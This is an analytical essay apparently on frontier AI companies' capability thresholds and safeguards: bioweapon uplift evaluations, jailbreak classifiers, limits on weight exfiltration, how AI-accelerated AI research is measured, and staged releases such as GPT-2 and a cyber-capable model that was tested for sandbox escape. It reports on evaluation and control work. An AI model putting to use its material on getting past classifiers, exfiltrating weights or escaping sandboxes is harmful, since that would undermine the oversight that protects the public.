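| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score, 22.1% | Above | Above |
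| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of questions on ordinary laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one long task but fell well short of it on the weapons questions, where it did slightly worse than older Claude models. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but that both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

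Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both long tasks, which called for more evaluation under Anthropic's scheme. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 based on the trial and the specialists' opinion. The trial had used an earlier and probably weaker snapshot of Sonnet 4, and Anthropic planned further tests but didn't expect them to change the result. So the two models ended up in different tiers because people weighed mixed results, not because only one model crossed a threshold. Soon afterwards, Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether companies' biology tests measure the risk of amateurs making weapons at all.

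### What the decision changed

When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it described launching Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a proactive step that its policy allowed. But according to the same announcement, the policy required the higher standard unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Under that wording, Anthropic could not have released Opus 4 at ASL-2 on the evidence it had. It could only have added the safeguards or waited for better evidence.

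Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the stricter safeguards in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company wasn't certain that the model posed a severe risk, but it hadn't ruled out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than he could otherwise.

The safeguards had two parts. To limit misuse, Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably extract long chains of dangerous help, rather than block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic uses the slower monitoring it had planned in 2024 as a backup. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the company generates similar ones and trains a new classifier on them.

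The other part was more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. The limit works because the weights are large. If they fill one terabyte and the connection allows 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice.

None of this appears to have delayed the launch. Anthropic's announcement mentions no delay, and according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided to prepare when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections. Karnofsky had hoped that companies would prepare early like this, but because Anthropic did, the case does not show what it would have done if the classifiers had not been ready in May.

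Outsiders could check part of the decision. Anthropic published most of the results above and shared its complete assessment with its outside testers, but kept some thresholds and scores from the public. It also said it might remove the protections if further testing showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs programs for its user, on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's framework puts a model in the High tier if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High.

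OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already on the cusp of the tier and that each new model was only slightly better than the last, so a company that asked only whether the latest step was alarming would pass the threshold without ever answering yes. This is a good argument for acting at some point, but neither the argument nor OpenAI's test results show when. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did best of all OpenAI's models but remained below the median expert.

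The agent's advantage was in research that draws on many sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that require searching the literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. In another part of SecureBio's testing, the agent began answering after a single short step of reasoning, apparently because its configuration had changed, and its scores fell below o3's, so those results probably understate its ability.

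OpenAI did not report a trial with novices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found in July 2025 that Anthropic was the only one of seven companies to have reported one. OpenAI instead asked seven experts for their assessment after each had spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that would not refuse requests. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with some laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. This is evidence of a real risk, though mostly from people more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's definition.

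Fortune (2025) reported that the extra safeguards included refusals and a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review. It also quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. The High tier also requires stronger security, but outsiders could check very little of it. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique published the following week, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had met its own security standard, and for setting a standard too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim of compliance.

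Two weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the early-warning level for helping a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties, and that the company needed more study to say whether the model had reached the threshold itself. The main evidence was the opinion of 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company, who judged that the model gave substantially more help than web searches with some steps of an attack. Outside testers found that it still made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

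Google DeepMind launched the model before it was clear whether the model had reached the threshold. It added filters, monitoring with human review, and bans for abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed the case for these measures before the launch. The company's security already met the level its framework sets for this threshold, so treating the model as dangerous required no new work to secure its weights. As with Anthropic and OpenAI, the known effect of the review was on safeguards, and there is no public sign that it changed the launch date.

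### Why written tests stopped ruling danger out

The written tests had worked well for weaker models because a model that failed them was unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten is dangerous, that a dangerous model passes a certain test 95 percent of the time, and that a harmless one passes 20 percent of the time. A model that fails has less than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, which is almost enough to rule out the danger. A model that passes has about a 35 percent chance, which is a reason to investigate further.

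If models in general get better at answering questions, until harmless ones also pass 95 percent of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10 percent, where it started. Almost every model passes, so the test is saturated and the company learns nothing from running it.

By the summer of 2025, virology tests were of little use for telling models apart. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the average expert on the questions with images, and Anthropic had still released it under ASL-2. On OpenAI's version of the test, even the much older GPT-4o scored above the human average. Google DeepMind treats its multiple-choice questions as testing knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

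All three companies wrote harder questions, but the main doubt about Opus 4 concerned practical skill. Making a weapon takes manual skill and the ability to notice that an experiment is going wrong, as well as knowledge, and nobody knew how much a chatbot helps with those skills. Anthropic reported that most of the experts it surveyed thought such tacit knowledge was important, while some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated. It called its own trial, which relied on written plans, a much weaker proxy than a realistic scenario. Measuring how much a chatbot helps with practical skills required testing novices in a laboratory.

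### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used the models.

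Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals and a well-equipped laboratory, but no instructions. Participants had to decide which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) achieved. The difference is well within what chance could produce.

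The more detailed results favor the AI group somewhat more. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

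Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model. In the task that involved analysing genetic sequences, the models often got the sequences and materials wrong, and a novice had little chance of noticing.

The researchers had expected about 19 percent of people to finish without AI and 40 percent with it, but far fewer did. At the low rates observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but the pooled estimate is better evidence that the help was not enormous.

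The top of that pooled range, 2.62, is just under the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable. The two numbers measure different things, since Anthropic's compares grades for a written plan and the pooled range compares success at laboratory work. Still, with this result in May 2025, Anthropic would have had a stronger case for leaving Opus 4 at ASL-2.

The case would not have been conclusive. The trial measured what a typical novice gains after four hours of training in how to use the models, and a determined attacker may be atypical and have relevant training. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, though the models could have examined it. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, however, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of effort. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it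 did at the bench. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also provides little evidence about later models. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while it was still running, and the paper appeared in February 2026, about nine months after Opus 4. A trial on this scale takes roughly 22,600 hours of paid participants' time. The funders, which included the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that brings together the major AI developers, could pay for another. But its results would also come too late, because no company holds a model back for nine months before deciding which safeguards it needs.

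### From known weapons to novel ones

OpenAI and Anthropic continued to take this precaution with later models. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025, describing the decision in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. Anthropic now calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 in July, and Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

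The threshold now in question is CB-2, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic rewrote it in May 2026 around the ability to replace a rare specialist on a well-funded team. Anthropic has judged that each of these models falls short of CB-2, but in the Mythos 5 system card it called this judgement much less clear than it had been for earlier models, and it again reported some uncertainty for Mythos 5.1.

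In May 2025 Anthropic moved Opus 4 up a tier because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, but in June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as below the higher threshold despite some doubt about novel weapons. Anthropic may well be right about Mythos 5, and concluding that a model has probably not crossed a threshold is different from being unable to tell. But outsiders can't know how much doubt would now be enough for Anthropic to move a model up a tier.

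Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, part of his series reviewing companies' system cards, agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. But he doubted that such tests would catch a step change in ability before it happened.

His doubt is reasonable, because precautionary activation works when a company sees a model approaching a threshold and has time to prepare. Anthropic had that time in 2025 because its models improved in steps small enough for Sonnet 3.7 to serve as a warning about Opus 4. If a single training run instead takes a model from clearly short of a threshold to well past it, no earlier result gives a warning. The company may still detect the ability before release, but it will not have built the safeguards, and it will have to either delay the release or launch with the protections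 it already has.

The evidence on novel weapons makes such a jump harder to see. For Mythos 5.1, that evidence came mostly from sessions in which people found that the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Such findings about one model give little idea of how capable the next will be.

### The costs of acting early and of acting late

Cautious safeguards mostly burden biologists. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly. It said they would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered, on average, in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The rate varies widely between users because most never ask about biology, while some ask mostly about it.

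Two months later, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had evidently come to think that most of the original blocks did little for safety.

So some researchers faced about two months of needless refusals because Fable 5 was released early. Launching later with better classifiers would have avoided this, but it would have delayed access for everyone else. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a programme through which biomedical organisations that need the barred topics can apply for the version with fewer restrictions. The programme helps established institutions more than students or small laboratories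 that lack the paperwork.

Acting early also makes the tier less informative. If a company puts a model in a tier only after showing that it is dangerous, the classification gives governments and competitors evidence they can act on. "We could not rule it out" is much weaker evidence, as Anthropic found when it wanted others to act too. Since 2025 the label has also stopped distinguishing between models. Opus 4, whose uplift was below Anthropic's own bar, and Mythos 5.2, released 18 months later, fall on the same side of the lower threshold. And a company that has already built the safeguards has little to gain from an expensive trial of whether it needed them.

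Waiting for laboratory evidence in May 2025 would have been worse. If Anthropic had released Opus 4 under the old safeguards in the meantime, the public would have used the model for nine months without the new classifiers. Anthropic could have added them later, but if the fear had been justified, it could not have taken back help the model had already given. If Anthropic had instead held the model until the results came in, everyone would have waited nine months for a trial that found no significant difference and was too small to rule out a moderate one.

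The trial makes it more likely that Opus 4 did not need the precaution, but taking it was still reasonable. Even a small chance of a mass-casualty attack justified safeguards that were nearly ready, added only moderately to the cost of running the model, and blocked only a narrow range of requests.

The same reasoning is much harder to defend at the threshold for novel weapons. The attackers there are well-funded, expert teams that can spend months looking for a jailbreak or try to steal the weights. Stopping them would take stronger security than ASL-3 requires, and a company can't put that in place in the last weeks before a launch. If it waits until it can no longer rule out the danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, its only remaining precaution may be to withhold the model.

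## Google DeepMind's early-warning levels and the tracking of AI research by AI

To avoid a last-minute choice between launching and withholding a model, a company has to notice a dangerous ability well before the model reaches it. Google DeepMind built its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1 of 17 April, around this kind of early warning. The framework also sets levels for AI that speeds up AI research, an ability that matters inside the company before anyone outside has the model.

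### The levels in version 3.1

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, its staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm and what minimum abilities it would need. They also set an alert threshold, the company's early-warning level, slightly below each CCL. It is meant to catch a model that might otherwise reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold in August 2025.

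Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark risks of less extreme harm that the company thinks already need managing. Alert thresholds instead indicate that a CCL may be near. The domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has both.

| Level | Definition for these weapons | What it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracked Capability Level | Help for attackers with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of attacks that cause "significant but not severe harm" | Proportionate safeguards, and an internal decision that the remaining risk is acceptable before external release |
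| Alert threshold | No public wording; staff set it from test results, expert opinion and other evidence | A closer look at how near the model is to the CCL, and a response plan |
| Critical Capability Level | Help for the same attackers, leading to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | The same process as for a TCL, plus a safety case (an argument that the severe risks are acceptably low) and a recommended level of security for the weights |

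The two definitions differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI team member, welcomes the new levels but finds no explanation of where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. An outsider couldn't tell which category an attack that killed fifty people would fall into.

If staff find that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, their response plan may also be to update the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has become too easy, as the written virology tests did. But because the thresholds aren't public, outsiders can't tell whether a change was justified or merely convenient. The GovAI analysis adds that Google DeepMind doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

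### How far a model can move between tests

The right gap between an alert threshold and the danger level depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. If a capability doubles every d months and the company tests every t months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) between tests.

If a capability doubles every three months and is tested every six months, it grows by 2^(6/3), or fourfold, between tests. A model that falls just short of the alert level at one test could be four times as capable at the next, so the alert has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. With a test every six weeks (1.5 months), the growth is 2^(1.5/3), or about 1.4-fold, and an alert at 70 percent of the dangerous level is enough.

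Doubling the pace of progress squares the required margin, unless the company also halves the time between tests. If the capability starts doubling every six weeks and the company still tests every six months, the capability grows sixteenfold (2^4) between tests.

A company can set the interval in months or in effective compute. Anthropic's first policy set it at a fourfold gain in effective compute or three months, whichever came first. A later version allowed six months. The table compares these rules at the ninefold yearly gain from the earlier example and at double that pace, an 81-fold yearly gain.

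| Rule | Growth between tests at 9× a year | Growth between tests at 81× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every three months | 1.7× | 3× |
| Every six months | 3× | 9× |
| At every fourfold gain | 4×, after 7.6 months | 4×, after 3.8 months |

A rule based on compute speeds up testing automatically when progress accelerates, and a rule based on the calendar doesn't. Anthropic's sixfold margin, which it has since dropped, would have covered a six-month interval at the ordinary pace, but not at double the pace. (Effective compute is itself only a proxy. A fourfold gain may add nothing to a model's skill in virology, or a great deal.)

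Google DeepMind's current framework sets no fixed interval between assessments. The company makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google, though it can skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. After a round of post-training on a later version, it checks whether the model's capabilities have improved enough to require another full assessment. It may also test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress is reducing its safety margin.

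Tying full assessments to releases can leave long gaps between them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon was Google DeepMind's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months. A capability that doubles every three months grows about fivefold in that time. The company released Flash models in between and may have run other checks, so the gap between tests was probably shorter. But it doesn't publish a testing schedule that outsiders could use to check the margin.

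### Measuring general progress

To use the formula, a company needs a value for d, which it can't get from tests that its models already pass. It needs a scale on which models have room to improve, and the best known is METR's time horizon. METR uses tasks that would take a skilled person anywhere from minutes to many hours, and fits a curve relating that human time to a model's chance of success. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. In March 2025, METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. At that rate, it would grow 1.8-fold in a six-month testing interval. If d were three months, it would grow fourfold, and the margin would have to be much larger.

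The measure has limits that matter more as models improve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR concentrates on software tasks because they have clear criteria for success and agents can check their own work, so the horizon may not apply to messier jobs. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is always much shorter but more useful for deciding what to give an agent without review. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but once a model can do most of them, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures.

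Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index on which Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 in September 2026. The previous large Gemini had scored 30 and the latest Flash model 41, so the gain was 23 points or 12, depending on which predecessor is used as the baseline.

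A trend in such an index is more informative than one jump, but equal gains in points don't necessarily represent equal progress. Going from 30 to 40 may take much more or much less research than going from 40 to 50. The score also depends on which tests are included and how they are graded. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes tests graded by AI models, one of them by Gemini 4 Argon. A developer can also raise its score by training for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

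Neither instrument shows directly whether a model can do AI research. Part of that work is choosing experiments, a skill often called research taste, which matters because computing power for experiments is scarce. The *TastyBench* benchmark tests whether models can predict that an approach will work before anyone tries it. It treats research taste as a multiplier on compute, since a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware.

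Research taste is hard to test, partly because experienced researchers disagree. Anthropic collected 92 comparisons between safety research proposals for TASTE, a benchmark of research judgement, and estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time.

Models have so far done poorly at another part of research, coming up with new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. The test covers only one technique, and others might suit the agents better. By contrast, Owen and Bye cite evidence that AI can already write research software, create datasets and improve a result on a fixed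 measure. An organisation that tracked only one of these skills would get a misleading picture of how close it was to automated research.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own pace

Two of the critical capability levels (CCLs) in Google DeepMind's framework concern AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can fully replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The company may use its own rate of progress as evidence for these levels, reasoning that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into such research than it does.

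Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end, but was automating some components while people remained involved.

The two findings are compatible, because automating part of a job saves time only on that part. As an invented example, suppose coding used to take 30 percent of a researcher's time, AI now makes 20 percent of the code changes alone, and a person needs a quarter of the former time for each of the rest. Coding then takes a fifth as long as before (0.8 × 0.25), but the other 70 percent of the work hasn't changed, so the researcher is only about 1.3 times as fast overall. A company can therefore automate most of its programming without dramatically speeding up its research.

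The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in 2026. If the share of AI-written code tripled across Google while DeepMind still found no significant acceleration of its research, that share is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

In a late-November interview, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster release schedule, which saw four Gemini 4 models released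 between 13 October and 18 November, but did not claim that the process runs without people.

Kavukcuoglu had been more cautious a few days before. He said on the company's podcast that agents now control part of the lab's computing power and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini, but that full recursive self-improvement was still far away (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). The company hasn't disclosed how much computing power the agents control.

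The October report and the November interview can both be true, because AI can be a major cause of progress without making progress faster. Suppose a lab's researchers produced 10 units of progress in 2024, and the same effort would now produce only 7 because they have already made the easier discoveries. If AI supplies the missing 3, progress continues at the old rate, but 30% of it depends on AI. The faster releases don't require faster research either, since four models of different sizes can share most of the underlying work.

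The two accounts are harder to reconcile if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had raised the rate of progress. The October report found no significant acceleration, and it seems unlikely that this changed within a few weeks, though three of the four models came out after Argon. The setting may explain some of the difference. A finding of substantial acceleration makes the company look successful in a newspaper interview, but in a safety report it would mean that a model had reached a CCL and needed stricter security and a safety case. It is more likely that AI now does a good deal of the work at Google DeepMind and that the work isn't yet going much faster, but an outsider can't confirm this without the company's internal data.

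### What a threshold for automated research should measure

A threshold for biological weapons concerns what people could do with a model after release, so testing the model before release can be early enough. But a model can affect the pace of AI research as soon as staff start using it, so a threshold for AI research has to capture effects inside the company, and do so early.

Inputs, such as how much work AI agents do, are the easiest things to count. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 agents had still done less work than people. But an agent-workday may produce a useful result or a discarded experiment. Growth in code has the same weakness. Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output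 how much faster its researchers have become, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Staff surveys aren't much better. METR's (2026) review of the research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's poor record of answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could replace researchers.

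Even accurate survey results would have to be converted into a rate of progress, and the two can differ widely. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Progress in effective compute comes partly from more hardware and partly from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve three times as fast for the total rate to double. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the compute grows no faster than before, researchers have to be about nine times as productive (3 × 3) to make algorithms improve three times as fast. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine, and she raises the estimate to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about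 twelve times.

So a lab whose researchers work twice as fast may see little change in its overall pace. This is another reason to believe Google DeepMind's October account. It also means a company could have automated a very large share of research by the time its pace of progress has doubled, so a doubling is a late point for a first warning.

Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's acceleration level both avoid the conversion by measuring the rate of progress itself. The best public test of this approach took place at Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 with access to interviews and internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as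 Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

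METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On those central figures, AI contributed roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. Progress with AI was therefore about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without it, short of the doubling that version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires. At the top of the interval, the same calculation gives just over two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, but the estimate is too uncertain to settle the question.

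A sharp threshold at a twofold speed-up also encourages a company to present an uncertain result as clear. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

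Outsiders can't easily check either view. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry if pace is the problem. But METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had to discuss that finding without much of the evidence for it.

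Measuring the rate also takes time. Suppose a lab's progress doubles in speed and the lab needs six months of data to be confident of this. By then it has made progress that would have taken a year at the old pace, with its old safeguards still in place. A threshold based on historical rates, like Google DeepMind's, may also miss a lab where progress stays steady only because of AI.

A better threshold would be defined by how much AI speeds up research, since that is what pacing is meant to control. The company would report the speedup as a range and act when it couldn't rule out that the true value was above the threshold, as Anthropic did with biological weapons in 2025. Tests of research skill, such as the one Owen and Bye describe, and the amount of research that agents do would serve as alert thresholds, because they could give a warning before the rate of progress does. These indicators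 are crude, but a false alarm at this stage need only lead to a closer look.

Google DeepMind's stated concern about automated research is that it may reduce society's ability to manage the risks of AI. That danger depends on the speed of progress, but also on whether safety research and supervision keep up and whether people understand what the agents are changing. A company should therefore also track the share of the agents' work that people review. A sharp fall in that share would be a clear warning even if progress kept to its usual pace. The company would need a strict definition of review, because the word can mean careful reading or a quick approval.

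Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has applied its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models at the research levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes this change to the risks such deployments can pose. Under version 3.1, an internal body must accept a safety case before staff use a model at one of these levels for high-risk work such as automating research. This requirement could slow a lab down because it applies to the use that speeds up progress. But the company explicitly exempts further development, so it can keep training the model while it prepares the case.

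The wording of the acceleration level creates another gap, because a model reaches that level only after its use has accelerated AI progress. The review that is supposed to come before internal use therefore can't begin until that use has had its effect, unless the alert threshold triggers it earlier. Google DeepMind hasn't published where that threshold is.

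## Limited release: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Limited release does little to slow a company's own research, but it can give outsiders time to prepare before everyone has the new ability. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that seems weak today, and Anthropic did so in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

### GPT-2's four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent, often muddled prose. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages.

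OpenAI had no safety framework in 2019, so no test result triggered its decision to limit GPT-2's release. The nearest thing it had to a rule was a line in its 2018 charter, where it wrote that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. OpenAI also wanted to start a discussion about when AI researchers should hold work back.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
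| 14 February | 124 million | Published a paper and samples from the largest model |
| May | 355 million | Gave the two larger models privately to researchers working on misuse |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a six-month review and announced work with four research institutions |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2's text |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, studied how convincing people found the text, tested detectors, and tracked how close others were to building a similar model. Researchers at Cornell had people rate the credibility of generated news stories. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. So by August the public already had a model almost as convincing as the one OpenAI was still withholding. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model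 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, but the company thought that rate was too low to rely on the detector alone.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. That was some reassurance about the smaller models but little about the largest one, because few people had access to it.

On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI had therefore kept the full-sized model from the public for about six months before anyone could download an equivalent, and it released its own copy 75 days later.

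The people at risk could also do little to protect themselves during the delay. Researchers could improve detectors, but nobody could fix readers' tendency to believe a plausible article. By contrast, once someone finds a software flaw, the software's maintainers can usually repair it.

### What Mythos Preview could do

In tests before the April 2026 announcement, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could, with little human help, discover zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers and turn many of them into working attacks. The largest improvement was in building the attacks. The clearest figures are in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which compares the two Mythos models with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best ordinary model at the time.

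| Task, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Find a memory-safety crash in open-source software, unguided | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Build a full working exploit for the Firefox 147 browser | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 could find flaws nearly as well as Mythos Preview but could seldom exploit them. (The Firefox test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so these exploits would not have worked on an ordinary user's computer.)

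Outside testers also found both strengths and limits. Anthropic reports that an early version completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defenders and little monitoring. In a harder test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Anthropic's management chose to restrict Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, although these hadn't triggered any rule. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction, and the company judged that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone had the model. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers for cyber risk. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower tier, for models that still need human input to complete large operations. Mythos Preview's results were mostly a little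 weaker, so it would presumably have been in that tier too.

### Who got it, and what they were to do

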